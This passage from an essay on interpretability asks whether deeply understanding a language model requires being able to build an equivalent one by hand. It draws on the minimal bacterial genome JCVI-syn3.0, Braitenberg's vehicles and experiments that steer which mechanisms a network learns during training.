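Biologists have tried this kind of test on a bacterium. *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues, 2016) describes how a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute tried to make a bacterium with only the genes it needs to grow in a rich laboratory medium. The team started from a synthetic near-copy of the *Mycoplasma mycoides* genome, which has 901 genes. To decide which genes to remove, they combined published findings with an experiment that inserted short pieces of DNA at random places in the genome. If cells survived an insertion in the middle of a gene,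 the team counted that gene as unnecessary. They deleted 440 genes, made the new genome in eight segments, and tested each segment in a cell whose other seven segments were original. Only one of the eight produced living colonies, and those grew poorly.

One reason was that cells can survive without some genes but grow very slowly. The team kept these genes in the next design. Each of the eight new segments then worked when the rest of the genome was original, but a cell with all eight died. Bacteria often have two genes for the same vital job. If one segment lacks the first gene and another lacks the second, the cell can survive with either new segment alone but dies with both.

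Researchers who replace one MLP or switch off one attention head are also testing a single part while the rest of the model is intact, so other components can compensate for it. Even if a hundred such tests succeeded, the hundred explanations might not work together.

However, a failed build doesn't show how serious the gap is. In one segment, the team had accidentally deleted a promoter, a stretch of DNA that a cell needs to start reading a gene. This was more like a typing error than a mistake about how cells work.

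### Could someone understand a model without being able to build it?

Four objections lead to the conclusion that building is not necessary:

| Objection | First premise | Second premise |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | Astronomers deeply understand how stars shine | Nobody can make a star |
| Degrees of knowledge | A person can know a great deal about a video game | The same person may be unable to write it |
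| Checking | To understand an explanation, a person only has to follow and check it | Checking can be far easier than producing |
| Incompressible knowledge | Someone could know every principle by which a model works | No person could hold all the knowledge needed to build it |

#### Stars

Astronomers know that the Sun fuses hydrogen into helium, and they can calculate a star's brightness from its mass and composition. They can't make a star like the Sun, but only because they don't have the roughly 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> kilograms of gas it would take. A defender of the criterion can therefore reply that understanding something requires only being able to build it in principle.

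This reply is only a very small concession for a language model, because the materials are numbers in a file. Typing the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B at one per second would take almost 13,000 years, but a computer could write them quickly if somebody knew what values they should have.

"In principle" needs a limit. If it included every discovery a person might one day make, anyone could build anything in principle. The builder should have as much time, material and storage as she likes, but only the knowledge she has now.

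#### Degrees of knowledge

In 2023, someone replied to the LessWrong comment with the example of the game Borderlands 3. They knew the game well and could even alter saved games with an editor, but thought they would have had almost no chance of creating it, even with a team and with the code already written. They argued that our knowledge of most things is partial, including neuroscientists' knowledge of the brain.

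This is right about knowledge in general, but players and programmers know different things about a game. A player knows what the game does. Someone can give a character more money by changing a number in a saved game without knowing anything about the code that reads it. Similarly, researchers can steer a language model using a direction in its activations without being able to trace the direction's effects through the later layers.

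The criterion also allows for degrees of understanding, depending on how much of the system a person could build. A player who had worked out how the game calculates damage could write that part of it. By this standard, people deeply understand induction heads and understand whole language models only a little. Few programmers could write a large modern game alone, so it seems fair to count what a team could build.

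#### Checking

The same reply compared understanding to the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. For example, checking that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, but finding those factors by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 attempts. For numbers with hundreds of digits, no known method on an ordinary computer finds the factors in a reasonable time, but checking them is still easy. Researchers might likewise confirm an explanation of GPT-4 that they could never have found themselves.

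But once a person has seen the factors, she can write them down as easily as whoever found them. Under the criterion, she can take the explanation from any source. Many programmers can write a fast Fourier transform after reading how it works, though few would have invented it.

In another online discussion, one participant pointed out that any network whose neurons set negative numbers to zero can be converted exactly into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree might be enormous, and a search among decision trees might not find it in any practical amount of time. This is a good reason to train networks instead of searching for trees, but it does not count against the criterion, because a translation of a trained network would meet the criterion if people could follow it.

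People can sometimes check an explanation without being able to follow it. A patient reader could confirm every line of Huang and colleagues' 16-million-line translation of a small transformer and still be unable to explain how the transformer finds the most frequent letter. She couldn't reproduce the translation, but she doesn't understand it either, so she is not an example of someone who understands a model but can't build it.

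#### Incompressible knowledge

Lillicrap and Kording argue that anything with human-like abilities must contain a lot of knowledge that doesn't follow from any principle. They cite an estimate that people know about 30,000 categories of objects, and suggest that people may know megabytes about each, which would total 30 gigabytes at one megabyte each. They think communicating a working model of such a complicated domain is presumably hopeless.

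Separating the general mechanism from the stored content answers this objection for facts such as what balloons are made of. The builder doesn't have to remember the thirty gigabytes, which fit on a cheap memory stick, as long as she knows what the entries mean and how her program uses them. Lillicrap and Kording also recommend separating compact principles from incompressible data, but their principles are the network's architecture, loss and learning rule, and their data are what the network learns from. This leaves out how the finished network uses what it has stored, which the builder must write to meet the criterion.

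Go, their other example, is a bigger problem. Its rules fit on a page and involve no facts about the world, so an encyclopedia would not help. A short program could in theory play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but it would never finish. A program fast enough to be useful has to judge positions without examining every continuation, and nobody knows a short way to do this. According to Lillicrap and Kording, people have long tried to distil the game into instructional books, largely without success.

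They describe the rules of good play as heavy-tailed, which means that however many rules a person learns, the remaining ones still matter a lot. For example, if there were a million useful rules, and the second were worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the best 100 would provide only 36% of the total value and the best 10,000 would provide 68%, whereas in tic-tac-toe three rules provide all of the value.

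Such rules are not clearly either mechanism or content. A builder could not look them up as facts, and there are too many of them to form a general mechanism that a person could learn. If a language model's ability consists mostly of rules like these, separating mechanism from content will not make it possible to build such a model by hand.

Even then, building could be necessary for deep understanding, because people might be unable to understand such a model deeply, a possibility Lillicrap and Kording allow for. A critic could reply that someone who knew the best 10,000 rules, and what the others were like, would already understand the model deeply. That seems reasonable, and it fits the criterion if an "equivalent" model can perform somewhat worse than the original. How much worse is a matter of choice, and the more the remaining rules contribute to performance, the larger the allowed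 drop would have to be.

Chess is a more encouraging example than Go. For decades, chess programs judged positions with rules that programmers wrote and adjusted by hand. These programs already played better than any person when neural networks replaced the rules.

### A living cell with unexplained genes

Some ways of making a thing require very little understanding of it. Anyone who gathered enough hydrogen in one place would get a star, even if they had never heard of fusion, because gravity would compress the hydrogen until fusion began. The bacterium is a more interesting example, because its makers chose every gene.

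After their first design failed, Hutchison and colleagues repeated the random insertions on a larger scale, making about 30,000 different ones. They then let the cells multiply for more than 40 generations to see which of the damaged ones died out or fell behind. This sorted the 901 genes into 240 the cell could not live without, 229 it needed to grow well, and 432 it did not need. After three more rounds of design and testing, they had a cell called JCVI-syn3.0 with 473 genes. Its genome is smaller than that of any known natural cell that can reproduce on its own. A population of these cells doubles about every three hours, compared with one hour for the cell they started from.

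The team had made a working cell and could read every letter of its genome, but they could not say exactly what 149 of its 473 genes do. For 84 of them, they knew the general type of molecule the gene produces, but not what it acts on or why the cell needs it. They knew nothing useful about the function of the other 65.

The team used blind optimisation to build the cell, so the cell does not clearly show that being able to build something is insufficient for understanding it. The team could tell from random insertions whether the cell needed a gene, but not what the gene was for, so the search was blind in the same way as gradient descent. Hutchison and colleagues write that they did not initially know enough to design a working minimal genome from first principles.

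They also took the genes from an existing bacterium and put the finished genome into a living cell of a related species, which already had the machinery to read it. Someone who copied a third of a language model's weights without being able to say what those weights did would fail the construction criterion for the same reason. The cell is therefore a counterexample only to the looser claim that people understand whatever they can assemble from parts they know will work.

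Biologists have since explained many of the genes. *Unknown unknowns* (Danchin and Fang, 2016) looked for missing functions as an engineer would. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have assigned functions to several dozen genes, some of which probably do jobs the 2016 analysis overlooked, such as removing damaged proteins. About 15% of the genes still had no known function. The 2026 paper uses sequences and predicted three-dimensional protein shapes to suggest functions for about a quarter of these. One of the proteins may bring sugar into the cell. Another resembles a bacterial toxin, although the cell grows worse without it.

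Having the cell helped this work by giving biologists a short list of genes, nearly all of which must do something important. They can also predict a good deal about the cell before they have explained every gene. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (2026) uses a computer model of a whole minimal cell, which takes 45 minutes to copy its DNA and 105 minutes to complete its life cycle in the model.

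### Is inventing easier than analysing?

In his book *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg argued that it is easier to invent a mechanism than to find out how an existing one works. His main reason, quoted in Swarthmore's student laboratory exercise *Braitenberg Vehicles* (2007), was that many different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour, so nobody can tell from behaviour alone which one is inside.

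Some of his imaginary vehicles have just two light sensors and two motors. If each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, more light on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle turns left, towards the light. In the Swarthmore exercise, three simulated robots of this kind move around, two of them with light bulbs on their backs. The students ask people to describe what they see, and record whether those people say the robots "like" or "want" things. An engineer who knew nothing about the crossed wires could build robots that behave in much the same way, using a camera and a program that calculates the direction of the nearest lamp.

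This is a good argument against the weak version of the criterion, which requires only the same ability. It applies less directly to analysing language models, because Braitenberg was writing about people who try to guess a mechanism without looking inside, whereas researchers can read and change every weight in a model they have a copy of. Braitenberg also argued that an analyst has to search for the right explanation, while an inventor can work forward from a known starting point, and this applies even when the analyst can look inside.

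Writing a network by hand is easier than explaining a trained one only when the writer already knows a method that would work. ARC wrote a small network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers more reliably than a trained one, but could not fully explain the trained one. For language, writing a network by hand has turned out to be very hard too.

Braitenberg thought that people tend to overestimate the complexity of mechanisms they analyse. In *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy* (1997), a review of Braitenberg's book, Shalizi says this suggests that nature's methods may not be impossibly complicated. A vehicle with two wires is weak evidence that the same is true of a language model with billions of weights.

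An imitation can also match a network on every available example and still differ from it elsewhere. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used small transformers that learn to judge whether a string of brackets is correct. The training examples leave out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Two rules therefore fit all the training examples:

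- *Equal-Count* accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- *Nested* accepts a string only if every bracket also closes in the right order.

Some of the transformers learn something close to the first rule and others something close to the second. A programmer who had seen only the training examples could write either rule and match every network on all of those examples. But given "))((", the program would produce a different answer from the networks that had learned the other rule.

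### Does guided training still count as blind?

Wang and Murfet then tried to choose which rule the networks would learn. Training is less obviously blind if people know what it will produce.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), by Thomas McGrath, describes a plan for training of this kind, which he calls intentional design. McGrath wants people to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts of this the model keeps. He says it is a common misconception that Goodfire wants to write neural networks by hand.

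A model trained on solutions to maths problems written in the style of a pirate normally gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to split the proposed change in the model into labelled parts, so that a person can keep the maths and reject the pirate talk. Removing the pirate directions from each update fails because the model learns the same style another way, but McGrath says that other methods work.

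He places intentional design between accepting any algorithm that gives the right outputs and being able to say "I know how to write the program by hand". He compares moving from ordinary training to intentional design with moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering. So far, Goodfire's methods can shape fairly simple behaviours and rewire small circuits. Specifying complicated computations is a long-term goal.

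In the pirate example, a person decided that the model should not learn the style in training, but no one decided how it should do the maths. The person may be able to tell from a feature's label that the model is learning arithmetic, but not how it will do the arithmetic.

Researchers can sometimes predict the result of training without knowing the mechanism. In *Predictive Data Debugging*, Bergen and colleagues (2026) studied training on people's preferences between answers. Before training began, they could predict which behaviours it would strengthen or weaken, and their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned. Similarly, a dog breeder can predict that puppies will have short legs without knowing which genes are responsible.

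Wang and Murfet come closer to choosing a mechanism. They measure how much some property of a network's structure would change if a training example counted for slightly more. They put these responses in a matrix, χ. With *h* for the weights on the training examples and μ for the properties, a small change in the weights has this effect:

$$d\mu = \chi\, dh$$

To get a change they want, they solve the equation backwards for the smallest suitable adjustment, where χ<sup>†</sup> is a kind of inverse of χ:

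$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu$$

For example, suppose adding one unit of weight to example A raises the property by 3, and adding one unit to example B raises it by 1. The smallest adjustment that raises the property by 1 adds 0.3 to A's weight and 0.1 to B's, since 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.

They first tried this on induction heads in a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. During training, when they ignored the tokens most closely linked to these heads, the heads almost never formed. When they gave those tokens two or four times the usual weight, the heads formed sooner. At four times the weight, the models often had three induction heads instead of one or two.

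For the bracket task, the property was how precisely the weights have to be set for a network to follow each rule. In theory, when two solutions have the same loss, training tends to favour the one that tolerates more variation in its weights. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would make one rule require more precise weights. For *Nested*, these were strings that were correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject such strings, so the new examples were consistent with both.

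| Training examples | Average accuracy on strings such as "))((" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More strings that are almost correctly nested | 0.004 |
| More strings that have almost equal numbers of brackets | 0.497 |

A network that follows *Nested* scores close to 1 on this test, and one that follows *Equal-Count* scores close to 0. With the first set of added examples, all 100 networks learned *Equal-Count*, as predicted. The second set pushed them towards *Nested*, but less strongly. Wang and Murfet had meant the second set to make *Equal-Count* require more precision, but both rules came to require less, and the requirement for *Nested* fell more. In that experiment, they got roughly the result they wanted without correctly predicting how it would come about.

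If the aim is just a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, the first result is not blind in any important way, because the researchers chose the rule and any weights that follow it would do. They would still have to look inside a particular network to find out how it compares the numbers. Much less of a language model is specified. Changing the weight of some tokens can encourage or prevent an induction head, but nobody has chosen most of the rest of the model.

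*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers have mostly described which mechanisms networks learn, and that explaining how and why these mechanisms form is still a promising area for research. If a theory could predict from the training text every mechanism a model would learn, developers would know what they were building before they trained it, even though gradient descent would perform exactly the same arithmetic.

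### The version that survives

A version of the criterion close to the middle one survives the objections to necessity. People deeply understand how a trained model works only if they could specify another model that matches its outputs to a stated tolerance and works by the same general mechanism, and could explain what each part of that mechanism does. They may work as a team with unlimited time and materials, but they can't rely on new discoveries. They may look up stored content, and they may use an optimiser for details that don't affect how the model works.

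This claim applies only to understanding how a model works as a whole. Someone can understand a single circuit, detect a harmful request or know what a model tends to do while still being far from understanding the whole model.

Anyone who could meet this standard would also understand the model's general mechanism, but mainly because they would have to explain each part. A typist who copied out a well-documented program line by line would have built it without understanding it. But people who can explain every part they know of may have missed others, as the biologists did with their first genome. Building and running the model would reveal many such omissions, but it would not show that the original works the same way. The builders would also have to run causal tests on the original.

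The standard may also be impossible for people to meet. If much of a language model's skill consists of a long tail of small rules, as skill at Go does, a team could write down the most important rules and still build a model that performs much worse than the original. They would then deeply understand only the part of the original's ability that their model reproduced.
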